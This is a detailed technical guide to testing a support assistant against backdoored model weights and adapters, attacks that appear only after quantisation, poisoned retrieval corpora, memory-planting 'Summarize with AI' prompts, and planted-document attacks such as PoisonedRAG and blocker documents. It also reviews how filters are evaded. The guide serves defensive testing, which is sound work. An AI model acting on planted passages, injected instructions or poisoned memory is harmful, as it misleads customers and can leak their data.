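An adapter consists of the changes its author made to the base model, so anyone who downloads one can inspect those changes directly. This should make statistical tests on the weights more effective, and on small models it does. Khilar cites studies in which classifiers separated poisoned adapters from harmless ones perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At 7 billion parameters, the AUROC fell to 0.65 (guessing would give 0.5). One of the studies needed 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, a collection few companies could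 assemble.

A tester can also attach the adapter to its base model and scan the two together. In Microsoft's test of 41 backdoors, the scanner found 9 of the 12 that came from LoRA adapters, 11 of the 12 that came from QLoRA adapters, and 16 of the 17 that came from training all the weights. QLoRA compresses the base model while training the adapter. The groups are too small to show that adapters are harder to scan. If the company uses two adapters at once, it should scan that combination as well.

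Some poisoned adapters have no trigger phrase for a scanner to find. For example, an adapter could recommend a certain repair shop whenever a customer asks about repairs. To detect this, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, compare a fine-tuned model with its base in two stages. First, both models read the same texts for many different tasks, and a program measures how much their predictions of the next token differ. If the two sets of probabilities are p and q, and m is their average, the difference is

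½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

which is zero when the models agree exactly. The program keeps the three tasks with the largest average difference. It then samples answers from both models and looks for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. It raises an alarm if such a phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers to a task.

Sun and colleagues tested this method on 216 poisoned models and report few false alarms on clean ones. Most of the poisoned models had between 10 and 50 poisoned examples in their training sets. The method can find only tasks on the tester's list, and it would miss a repair shop that appeared in half of the answers. It would also produce false alarms for the support assistant, which is supposed to have learned the company's name and returns address from the tickets. Staff would have to check each new phrase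 against the company's policies.

### Behaviour that appears only after quantisation

Quantisation compresses a model by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values, so it can run on cheaper hardware. With 4 bits per weight there are only 16 values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, so many different models compress to the same one. In 2024 Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this by publishing a model that behaves well at full precision but rounds to one that misbehaves. A scan of the published weights would find nothing wrong, because the bad behaviour does not exist until the user compresses the model.

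This attack needs no trigger, so the compressed model may misbehave on ordinary prompts. Ordinary tests will catch this if someone runs them on the compressed copy. The company should give the original and compressed models the same prompts and investigate any difference larger than a small loss of quality. If it plans to use two compression methods, it has to test both, because each rounds differently. Microsoft's QLoRA results do not cover this attack, because those backdoors came from poisoned examples, not rounding.

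### A test plan for the support assistant

The company ranked a backdoor in the weights as its least likely threat, so it might allow one week for these tests. Suppose it will compress the assistant to 4 bits before launch. It could test each version as follows:

| Version | Test | What would stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, as downloaded | Microsoft's scanner, with staff reading the leaked text | A phrase that makes answers to unrelated questions alike |
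| Assistant, compared with the base model | Search for new phrases in 60 common support tasks | A name, link or claim that company policy does not explain |
| Assistant, compared with the base model | Activation matching on varied customer messages | A subject that stands out for no known reason and leads to harmful answers |
| Assistant with imitation plugins | Look-up of 5,000 candidate phrases | A phrase that causes an unauthorised plugin call |
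| The 4-bit copy that customers will use | Microsoft's scanner and the look-up again, plus a comparison of answers | Harmful behaviour, even if the uncompressed version lacks it |

The two comparisons with the base model can reveal only what fine-tuning added. If the base model already has a backdoor, the assistant will probably inherit it, and both models may respond to the trigger in the same way.

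The look-up's success depends on its list of candidates, in which the company should include product names, dates, phrases that recur in the tickets, and everything that leaked from the base model. Trying 5,000 phrases on 150 prompts, with answers of 32 tokens, means generating 24 million tokens, which would take a little over three hours at 2,000 tokens a second. The plugins must be imitations that record each call without carrying it out, because a successful test would otherwise send a real email.

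To measure how well the tests work on its own models, the company can train 20 small adapters with harmless backdoors, five of each kind it fears, and ten adapters without any. It should train the clean adapters on data it trusts rather than on the tickets, which may contain poison. As with the planted tickets, someone other than the tester should keep the list of which adapters have backdoors. If the tests raise no alarm on the ten clean adapters, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%.

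If the tests find nothing in the real assistant, the registry entry might read: "On 20 March we ran the planned tests on the 4-bit weights with the hash recorded above, using 510 sampled outputs, 5,000 candidate phrases and 60 support tasks. We found no backdoor. In trials, the same tests found 5 of 5 backdoors in which a made-up word triggered a fixed reply, 3 of 5 in which an ordinary phrase triggered a wrong return period, 2 of 5 triggered by a topic, and 0 of 5 triggered by a writing style."

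The company can then estimate how much a clean result should reassure it about each kind of backdoor. If p was the chance of that kind before the scan and d is the share that the tests catch, then, ignoring false alarms,

chance after a clean scan = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the company put the chance that the model has a backdoor that gives a fixed reply to a made-up word at 1%. The tests found all five imitations of this kind in the trial, which supports a catch rate of at least 55%. If a real backdoor would be as easy to find as the imitations, a clean scan lowers the chance to 0.45% or less. The trial gives no reason to think the tests catch backdoors that respond to a writing style, so a 1% chance of one of those stays at about 1% after a clean scan.

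## Vetting the sources a retrieval system reads

Even if its weights are sound, the support assistant can give a false answer if someone has tampered with one of its 200,000 documents. The company therefore has to decide, before customers use the assistant, which documents to allow into the corpus (the collection the retriever searches) and what to record about each one.

### Who can write to each source

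More people usually contribute text to the index than have editing rights to its sources. For example, a mail rule might save attachments from the support inbox to a shared folder, which the indexing software copies every night. Anyone with an email address can then add a file to the folder, even if they cannot open it. To find such routes, staff can trace ten recent documents from each source back to whoever wrote them.

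The result might look like this, with invented figures:

| Source | Documents | Who can change it, directly or not | What the assistant may use it for | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and product manuals | 4,000 | 12 editors | any answer | 12 months |
| Internal wiki | 60,000 | all staff, and a script that pastes in chat messages | instructions, but not prices or refunds | 6 months |
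| Shared folders | 40,000 | staff, holders of old links, anyone who emails support | nothing until an editor approves the file | 6 months |
| Summaries of past tickets | 56,000 | customers and support staff | answers to the same customer | 3 months |
| Copied public websites | 40,000 | site owners, commenters, whoever buys a lapsed domain | facts about other firms' products, with a link | 1 month |

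The fourth column gives each source's trust level as a rule that software can apply, which is more useful than a score such as 7 out of 10.

To test admission, a colleague with an outside email account and no special rights submits harmless files by every route she can think of, including the inbox, a ticket and a comment on a copied web page. Each file contains a different made-up code. The next day the tester searches the index for the codes rather than asking the assistant, because a passage can be in the index without ranking among the five that the model receives. Any code that arrived by a route the company hadn't approved counts as a failure.

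### Records, permissions and deletion

The indexing software should identify a document's source from the login or connection that delivered it, and ignore any author's name inside the file. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), a study of defences against planted documents, assumes that an attacker can choose all of a document's text and every field in which it describes itself. A tester can check the software by uploading a file from a junior account with the head of support in the author field. For a web page, an encrypted connection shows only that the page came from whoever controls the domain today. The company should also record the domain's registration date, which changes if the domain lapses and someone registers it again, but may stay the same if the domain changes hands before it lapses.

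Besides logging each document's hash and date, as the inventory requires, the company should keep every version and link each passage in the index to the version it came from. A tester can add a code to an approved page, search the index every five minutes, and note when the new passage appears and the old one disappears. If the new passage appears in ten minutes but the old one stays until a weekly clean-up, the assistant may retrieve both for days. Slower indexing gives reviewers time to catch a bad edit but also delays corrections. The company might hold outside pages for a day while letting editors publish urgent corrections at once.

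Each passage should also inherit its document's access permissions, and the retriever should apply them before it picks the five closest passages. If it picks five first and the customer may not see four of them, the model is left with only one. Permissions also limit how far tampering can spread. If the assistant can retrieve a ticket summary only for the customer who filed the ticket, a lie in that ticket cannot reach anyone else. The tester can check this by inventing two customers, filing a ticket that contains a code as one of them, and asking about the ticket as the other.

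Expiry dates remove pages that nobody maintains, but they are easy to set too short. Reapproving 60,000 wiki pages every six months would mean about 460 each working day, and staff would soon approve them without reading them. A more realistic policy is to review only the pages the assistant has recently retrieved and let the others expire.

To test deletion, the tester indexes a long document with a different code in each passage, deletes the original and searches for every code. Each passage needs its own code because a single code could miss a deletion job that removes only eleven of twelve passages. Deleted text may also remain in a second copy of the page, an automatic summary or a store of saved answers.

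### What a person sees and what the parser extracts

A reviewer approves a page by looking at it, but the model receives the text that a program called a parser extracts from the file. The parser may pick up white letters on a white background, text beyond the edge of the page, hidden spreadsheet rows, speaker notes, or the file's title and keyword fields.

To find hidden text, software can turn each page into an image, read the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and compare the result with the parser's output. The longest run of words that the parser found and OCR did not is a better measure than the overall similarity of the two texts. OCR errors tend to be scattered, and a hidden instruction of 40 words has little effect on overall similarity because it makes up only about 3% of a 1,200-word page. The company could stop any document with a run of more than eight words that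 OCR did not find. Many alarms will come from harmless text, such as picture descriptions for blind readers and collapsed menus, so the company should start with the sources that outsiders can write to.

OCR cannot detect characters that have no visible shape, so the software has to look for those separately. Deleting them all would damage some text, because Persian, Hindi and many emoji use invisible characters to control how neighbouring letters or symbols join. Tag characters, which are also invisible, can spell out an English sentence that a model may be able to read. Their main legitimate use is in a few flag emoji, such as Scotland's, so the software can remove them everywhere else.

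The parser can also lose things that a person sees. If an editor crosses out "60 days" and writes "30 days" beside it, a parser that ignores formatting will put both in the index. A "withdrawn" stamp stored as an image may vanish. The tester should prepare harmless files in every format the company accepts, some with a code in a hidden place and some with a visible correction, and check what reaches the index.

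A website can send different text to different visitors. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) found in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* that the programs that fetch pages for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models identify themselves by name, which would let a site recognise them and send them a special page. To detect this, the company's own crawler should sometimes fetch a page again as an ordinary browser, from a different network, and compare the two versions.

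### Searching the open web

If the company lets the assistant search the web when its own documents contain no answer, nobody can list who wrote the assistant's sources any more, and the company may not know which version of a page the model read.

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI search services keep copies of web pages by serving test pages with unguessable codes from their own servers. They asked each service for one code and later for another from the same page. If a service gave the second code correctly without a new request to the server, it must have kept a copy of the page. Services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused such copies to answer other users. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to more than a day. None of the services read text that appeared only through JavaScript, and xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a page. The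 company can use the same method to time how long a correction on its own website takes to reach the assistant. It should put corrections in plain text near the top of the page.

The mix of sources behind a search service can also change without notice. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites figures from the analytics company Promptwatch showing that Reddit's share of citations in ChatGPT's search held steady at an average of 3.83% for three weeks, then largely vanished within six days. A test of the service from last month may therefore not reflect the sources it uses now.

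### Attempts to plant material

People publish material for AI systems to retrieve, but that alone doesn't show that the material changed any answers. The best-known case is the Pravda network, whose websites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the network had about 150 sites. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this kind of publishing describe getting chatbots to repeat propaganda only as the network's "potential intent".

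NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard chose obscure prompts, did not publish them all, and counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The network's sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the sites to support a false claim.

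All 34 came from narrow prompts about details that the mainstream press had not covered, and none from widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that "data voids", topics on which few reliable pages exist, are a more likely explanation than successful manipulation. They acknowledge that the study is small. A German investigation also found little effect. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, reporters at the broadcaster NDR counted more than 800,000 articles on the network's German site, but chatbots named the network as a source in only 2 of 30 queries.

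A 2026 study by the think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a Russian influence operation that poses as a human rights group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected or debunked them. OpenAI replied that its model in the test had since been retired and was never the one in the public ChatGPT. In flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critic accepts that chatbots went along with leading questions about one time in six, but not that this shows websites were deliberately rigged.

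The other study, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), is by GDI, an organisation that monitors disinformation. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about topics in data voids. About 70% of each model's answers repeated the contested claim, including answers that repeated it in order to question it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

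GDI also tried excluding 191 suspect sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the exclusion list and for 1 with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to prove that the sites had no influence, but it shows that finding a propaganda site in the search results is weak evidence that the site caused the answer.

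Experiments with invented facts show cause more clearly, because no other page could have supplied the answer. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT repeated the claim within 24 hours. A Business Insider reporter then tried to take his title with her own article but failed, perhaps because the BBC and several blogs had by then repeated his claim, even if only to debunk it.

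Liu, Hong and colleagues ran a larger test in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). They made up a concept and posted about it on public platforms that AI search services often cite. Within seven days, 8 of 10 services had cited the posts. In the most affected case, planted details appeared in 65.7% of later answers. The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm published 13 posts in 28 minutes, and one service cited a post within an hour. The researchers chose topics with little competition from other pages and do not claim that they could change arbitrary answers.

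The studies suggest that planted text has a good chance of influencing answers on subjects that few other pages cover, but a poor chance on widely covered ones. The company is therefore more exposed than a newspaper reader, because only two or three pages on the web may answer a question like "What does error E17 mean on this kettle?" Commercial attempts are common enough that vendors openly sell tools for them, from about $520 for three months, according to The Cipher Brief, a security news site. It also reports that Chinese chatbots recommended a non-existent fitness tracker within hours of its promotion. Google now classes attempts to manipulate AI answers as spam, though McKaye (2026), in *Retrieval poisoning isn't a spam problem*, considers the rule almost unenforceable.

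### Reputation, agreement and citations

A domain's reputation gives the company some information about the site's owner but often little about who wrote a page. Of the 22 publishing platforms that Liu and colleagues tested, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. One article on a platform that the services often cited outperformed more than 20 posts elsewhere, and a self-hosted blog was still uncited after 40 posts. An attacker can therefore borrow a large site's reputation by opening an account there. The company should approve sites by section, for example accepting a manufacturer's manuals but not its user forum.

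Agreement between pages is good evidence only if their writers learned the fact independently. The Pravda network's sites mostly copy from elsewhere, so a hundred of them may amount to one source. At the price Liu and colleagues paid, an attacker can add another agreeing page for about a dollar. Lawfare describes how a story that fringe outlets repeat often enough can reach AI systems, which then reinforce it. The company can group pages with similar wording and look for the earliest in each group, as it did with near-duplicate tickets, though this fails if the attacker rewords every copy. For an error code, one page from the manufacturer is better evidence than ten pages that agree with each other.

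A citation check tests whether the cited page supports the sentence. It can catch a model that has misread its source, which Alyukov and colleagues say happens often, but it won't catch a planted page that supports a planted claim. The list of citations may also be incomplete. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. The company should log every page the model receives rather than rely on the links in its answer.

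### Memory that the assistant writes itself

Some assistants save notes from one conversation and read them in later ones, so these notes are also a retrieval source. Microsoft (2026) describes websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the site's owner as a trusted source. In 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 real businesses. Any site can add such a button with free software.

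Those figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not measure how many assistants saved the note or changed their recommendations. The company says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

The company should treat each saved note like any other document and give it a date, an expiry date, and a link to the conversation and documents it came from. The company could also forbid the assistant to save notes while reading outside text. That rule would not stop the buttons, because their instruction arrives as though the user had typed it. Asking users to confirm each note would at least give them a chance to notice something odd.

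To test memory, a colleague tells a trial assistant to remember "Harrow Post", an invented firm, as the preferred courier. The colleague tries this harmless instruction separately in a prefilled link, a web page and a ticket. The tester then opens a new conversation and asks which courier to use. The tester also reads the stored notes, because a note may be there without affecting the answer. Next, the tester repeats the question as a different customer, who should never see the note. Finally, the tester deletes the web page from the index and checks the notes again. Deleting a page does not normally delete the notes the assistant made from it, so each note needs a link to its source.

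Microsoft also suggests searching email and chat logs for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A match shows that someone received such a link, but staff have to check that person's saved notes to find out whether it worked.

### When a trusted source is wrong

Every control on sources relies on good sources supplying good documents. An attacker who steals one of the 12 policy editors' passwords can change a return period, and the new page will still have an authentic source, a correct version history and the highest trust level.

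Trust can even help him get past other checks. Kumar and Sahaym describe a rule that combines a content detector with each source's record, and blocks a document when its estimated chance of being malicious is at least

1 / (1 + ρκ)

Here ρ is how many times worse it is to admit a malicious document than to block a harmless one. The value of κ is 1 for an unknown source, falls as low as 0.25 for one with a good record, and rises as high as 20 for one with a bad record. If ρ is 10, the rule blocks a document from an unknown source when its estimated chance of being malicious reaches 9%, and one from the most trusted source when it reaches 29%. A document with an estimated chance of 20% would therefore get in only from a trusted source, and attackers have the most reason to steal trusted sources' accounts.

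In Kumar and Sahaym's experiments, no honest source carried a planted document, so the source label alone separated planted documents from clean ones perfectly. For this reason, they decline to present source trust as a detection result. Their study also leaves out well-written falsehoods from legitimate sources, which would include an editor's honest mistake.

The company can rely less on any one editor by requiring a second person to approve changes to prices, return periods, phone numbers and links. Software can also compare these facts with a record that other people maintain, such as the return period in the ordering system. To test both controls, an authorised colleague uses a real editor's login to change the return period from 30 days to 60 in a trial copy of the corpus. The second editor should stop the change before it reaches the index, but if he approves it, the comparison should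 raise an alarm. The comparison would not help if the ordering system's facts came from the policy page, so the company needs to find out where the facts in each record come from.

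## Attacking your own retrieval system with planted documents

Some false documents will get past the checks on sources, for example when someone steals an editor's password. The company can test the effect by planting false passages in a copy of its corpus, questioning the assistant, and counting how often it repeats them.

### Two hurdles

A planted passage works only if it ranks among the five retrieved passages and the model follows it instead of the genuine ones. Let r be the share of questions for which the retriever picks at least one planted passage, and c the share of those questions on which the answer changes. The attack success rate is r × c. If r is 80% and c is 70%, the attack works on 56% of questions. The tester needs both r and c, because the success rate alone does not show which part of the system needs fixing.

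*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these two hurdles the retrieval condition and the generation condition. A text can easily meet one and fail the other. A passage that only repeats the customer's question will rank very high, because its vector is nearly the same as the question's, but it gives the model no answer. A false statement on its own may rank too low to reach the model. The paper's planted passages therefore had one part for each condition, and in the simplest version the part for retrieval was the question itself.

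The attacker in that version could not see the corpus or the retriever, or put questions to the model. The attacker planted five passages per question among 2.68 million genuine ones from Wikipedia, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions, which came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. However, the attacker knew the exact wording of each question, and would not know in advance that a customer will write "can i still send the kettle back".

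*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) repeated the attack on 100 of these questions with a smaller model. The wrong answer appeared in 92 replies with five planted passages per question and in 64 with one. In 91 of the 92 cases, one of the five passages was enough on its own to produce the wrong answer. The others probably helped mainly by pushing genuine passages out of the top five results.

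### False facts, instructions and refusals

Later attacks use only one planted passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adopts this limit, and *DenialRAG* (2026) argues that it is the realistic case because an attacker who can edit one public paragraph or one internal page often cannot place several coordinated documents.

The newest single-passage attacks differ in how they treat the right answer. DenialRAG's passages state the right answer and reject it. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents the false answer as an update to older knowledge. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) that current models often reject open contradictions, so their passages avoid explicitly refuting the right answer. They report that their attack had the best overall results of the single-document attacks they tried. A company that tests only one of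 these styles could overestimate how well its system resists planted documents.

Dahal and Xiong also tried passages designed to mislead the model only when combined with a genuine passage. By a strict count, this worked for 7 of 311 questions on an 8-billion-parameter model and for none on a 70-billion-parameter model, so a tester can leave this test until last.

A planted document can also contain an instruction instead of a false fact. Zou and colleagues tried this as a comparison and found it less effective than their own method, partly because a bare instruction doesn't help the document rank higher in retrieval. They also cite studies in which detectors caught injected instructions with few false alarms. But an instruction could do more damage. It might make the assistant email someone's account details to a stranger, whereas a false return period misleads only the customers who ask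 about returns. Tests with planted instructions should therefore count plugin calls as well as wrong answers.

The third kind of attack makes the assistant refuse to answer. In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), a single "blocker" document stopped a system from answering a particular question. Someone might use one to hide a product recall. The paper's blockers, produced by automated search, were effective but easy to detect. The paper leaves open whether a natural-looking document without instructions could do the same, and whether one document could block a whole class of questions.

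Some defences make it easier for an attacker to cause refusals. If the assistant declines to answer whenever a detector finds a suspicious passage, the attacker only has to set off the detector.

### Filters between the retriever and the model

Most published defences examine the retrieved passages before the model reads them. The perplexity filter, which the company has already tried on its tickets, works badly here because planted passages are usually fluent. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) found that the filter detected passages full of computer-optimised tokens but missed those that simply included the question. In tests by Kumar and Sahaym, a perplexity filter that wrongly flagged 0.5% of genuine passages missed every passage planted using PoisonedRAG.

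A similarity filter flags passages that are unusually similar to the question. It can catch a copied question, but it may also flag the company's own help pages, which often use customers' questions as headings. Pathmanathan and colleagues' RAGMask hides a few words of a passage at a time. If the passage's similarity to the question drops sharply without those words, RAGMask discards them. It then ranks the passages again. Their other method, RAGPart, splits each document into fragments and averages the fragments' vectors in different combinations, which weakens the effect of one planted fragment. Neither method needs extra runs of the language model.

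Clustering filters look for planted passages that resemble one another. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, do this in four steps:

1. Retrieve ten passages instead of five, and drop near-duplicates.
2. Group passages whose vectors lie close together, with a distance limit that depends on the question.
3. Score every group of three or more by multiplying its closeness to the question, the logarithm of its size plus one, and its compactness.
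4. Remove the group with the highest score.

When the filter was tested against PoisonedRAG's published passages, the wrong answer still appeared in an average of 0.8% to 8% of replies across six models, depending on the dataset. The filter also removed 3% to 10% of the genuine passages. The rule about groups of three protects many genuine passages, but it usually protects a lone planted passage too.

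Contradiction checks use a language model to compare passages in pairs, then keep a large set that agree with one another. This works if most of the passages are genuine. But five planted passages that all give a return period of 60 days also agree with one another, so the check may keep them and discard the genuine ones. Kumar and Sahaym ran their version of one such check on ten passages, of which up to five were planted. It missed 93.5% of the planted passages and removed 45.8% of the genuine ones.

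A different approach measures how much each passage affects the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, have the model answer once with all five passages and once more with each passage left out. Every passage gets the score

(1 − s) + λ × max(0, ΔH)

where s is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, ΔH is the amount by which removing it lowers the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the weight of the second part. The method deletes the passage with the highest score. In the researchers' tests, this cut the attack success rate to zero, but they had written the planted passages themselves and had not yet tried PoisonedRAG's. Five planted passages with the same message would probably defeat it, since leaving out any one of them barely changes the answer and deleting one leaves four. It also takes six runs of the model per question.

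### Answering from each passage separately

In isolate-then-aggregate answering, the model answers the question several times, each time from a different passage or small group of passages, and a program combines the answers. A planted passage can then influence only the answer from its own group, so the system does not have to decide which passages are planted.

Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return a kettle, and the model answers from each of the five passages separately. Four answers are "30 days" and one is "not stated". An attacker who gets one passage into the top five also pushes out a genuine one. In the worst case, "30 days" loses a vote and "60 days" gains one, so the result is 3 to 1. The right answer wins whatever the planted passage says. In general, if the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the leader is sure to survive m planted passages when

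a − b > 2m

| Answers from five genuine passages | Worst case with one planted | Worst case with two planted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for "30 days" | 4 to 1, safe | 3 to 2, safe |
| 4 for "30 days", 1 not stated | 3 to 1, safe | 2 to 2, not safe |
| 3 for "30 days", 1 for "14 days", 1 not stated | 2 to 2, not safe | 1 to 3, not safe |

This kind of guarantee is called a certificate. It covers every possible wording of the planted passages, which no number of trial attacks can do.

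Real answers are harder to count, because "30 days" and "a month from delivery" may mean the same thing. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a system that extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could guarantee a correct answer despite one planted passage among ten. Many answers without this guarantee would still survive an actual attack. In trials with PoisonedRAG passages and planted instructions, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%.

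The certificate requires several genuine passages that each contain the answer. If only one page explains what error E17 means on a particular kettle, the right answer has one vote and cannot be certified against even one planted passage. Pathmanathan and colleagues object that in practice often only one passage contains the answer, and that running the model once per passage takes too much computation. The company could use the method only for questions about prices, refunds and safety, and make sure several separately maintained pages state those facts.

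A certificate also doesn't cover attacks larger than the m it assumes. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of RobustRAG with five planted passages per question and room for only five passages in the model's input. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one page, it endorsed the false answer to 71% of the 79 questions they compared.

### Why published results look too good

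Kumar and Sahaym's *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, a preprint from October 2026, surveys 21 published evaluations of defences against planted documents. In 8 of them, the planted passages verifiably contained the target question word for word, because PoisonedRAG's released code adds it to the front of every planted passage. In another 5, something else distinguished planted passages from genuine ones. In one of these, the planted passages were 119 to 162 words long and the genuine ones exactly 100, so a program that only counted words separated them almost perfectly. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate for the threshold they used.

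Kumar and Sahaym tested how much the copied question matters by deleting it from the front of PoisonedRAG's passages and changing nothing else. The retriever still placed 93% of the shortened passages in its top ten. A published filter called RAGuard (unrelated to the leave-one-out system of the same name) missed 19.1% of the original passages and 76.3% of the shortened ones, with a false-positive rate of about 6% both times. The researchers also ran a trivial detector that does little more than look for the question in the passage. It caught all the original passages, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%, but missed 88% of the shortened ones. A filter that does well on the original passages may therefore be doing little more than detecting the copied question.

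Passage length can mislead in the same way. In a medical corpus, the first stage of the TrustRAG defence, which clusters similar passages, caught every planted passage. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the passages to an ordinary length with shuffled words, that stage missed 82.7% of them. A detector they built went from missing none to missing 98.6%. Its AUROC was still 0.953, so it could still rank the passages fairly well, but its threshold was wrong. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false positives reduced the miss rate to 32.1%.

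These results come from small tests, with 40 questions for each combination of corpus and attack. The researchers also had to rebuild most of the defences, including RAGuard, from their published descriptions, so the original RAGuard might have done better. When they ran the original code of two clustering defences, deleting the question from the planted passages made much less difference. TrustRAG's first stage removed 99.6% of the planted passages with the question and 98.0% without it, because five passages about the same false answer still resemble one another. But it also removed about 12% of the genuine passages. When the filter received only the top five passages, which were often all planted, it left the model with no documents for 84 of the 100 questions, so despite the high removal rate, most customers would have received an answer based on no company document.

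*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tradeoff. Its attack leaves out the question and disguises false text among harmless text. TrustRAG could reduce the attack's success, but only with a substantial loss of correct answers on questions that depend on retrieved documents.

The number of planted passages matters as much as their wording. Dahal and Xiong tested two simple detectors based on the spread of the retriever's scores, with thresholds meant to give a 1% false-positive rate. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, each detector stopped 59 of the 60 replies that would have contained the wrong answer. With five planted passages, neither stopped any of the 96 such replies. A lone planted passage probably stands out because it scores much higher than the rest, while five high-scoring passages make each other less unusual. Clustering has the opposite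 weakness, as it is worse at catching a lone passage, so a defence needs testing with both one and five.

New attacks also target the clustering defences. The attack in *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varies the style and reasoning of the planted passages and uses one of them to cast doubt on the evidence for the right answer. It matched or beat earlier attacks in most cases across eight defences and an undefended system, with the largest gains against defences that rely on clustering or contradictions. The eight defences did not include GuardRAG, whose good results come from tests against attacks with more uniform passages.

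### Counting wrong answers

Many studies count an attack as successful if the reply contains the attacker's answer anywhere. If the attacker's answer is 60 days, the reply "One document says 60 days, but the policy is 30" counts as a success, even though it rejects that answer.

Dahal and Xiong show how much this can distort a result. They saved four replies to each question, with and without planted passages and with and without the TrustRAG defence. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, TrustRAG seemed useless because it removed the wrong answer from 20 replies and introduced it into 20 others. They then read all 40 pairs of replies and confirmed 16 of the 20 improvements but only 6 of the 20 new errors. In the other 14 apparent errors, the assistant had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. When a language model judged which replies endorsed the false answer, the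 count was 35 in 100 without TrustRAG and 11 in 100 with it.

In the same test, adding an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the number of endorsed false answers from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. The company should therefore test such an instruction before relying on it.

Chen and colleagues' *Divide and Doubt* avoids the first error by counting an attack as successful only if the reply contains the false answer and omits the right one. But this rule would count "You have 60 days, not 30" as a failed attack, even though it would mislead the customer. An automatic judge is not fully reliable either. Dahal and Xiong's judge agreed with human readers on 64 of 69 clear verdicts about endorsement, but gave no clear verdict on another 26 replies. It also gave no clear verdict on whether most of TrustRAG's answers to ordinary questions were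 correct, so the study could not establish whether the assistant remains useful with that defence. With only a hundred questions, the company can have people read the replies.

### A test on a copy of the assistant

The company can run its own test as follows:

1. Copy the corpus, retriever, model and filter to an isolated system that no customer can reach, and replace the plugins with imitations.
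2. Choose 100 questions on different subjects from recent customer messages. For half of them, several pages should contain the answer, and for the other half only one or two. Write down the right answer and a plausible wrong one.
3. Have someone who does not run the filter write five passages supporting each wrong answer, 500 in all. For every planted passage, she also writes a true one of similar length and style. Some of the true ones should announce a real change of policy.
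4. Prepare three versions of the planted passages. The first includes the question, the second omits it, and the third also has the length and variety of the company's ordinary pages. Change the true passages in the same way.
5. Index each version in a separate copy of the corpus. Add the true passages to another copy, and leave one copy unchanged.
6. Ask all 100 questions in each copy, with the filter off and then on, in wording that the writer of the passages has not seen. Keep the model's settings the same throughout.
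7. Log which passages the retriever picked and which the filter removed. Staff then judge the replies without knowing which copy produced them.

The tester puts the passages straight into the index, because this test measures what happens after the admission checks have failed. She should spread the planted and true passages across the same source labels, or the filter could recognise the planted ones by their source alone.

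The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Question included | Question omitted | Omitted, with ordinary length and varied style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passages retrieved, out of 500 | 430 | 260 | 240 |
| Questions with at least one retrieved, out of 100 | 98 | 84 | 80 |
| Retrieved planted passages that the filter missed | 43 (10%) | 130 (50%) | 180 (75%) |
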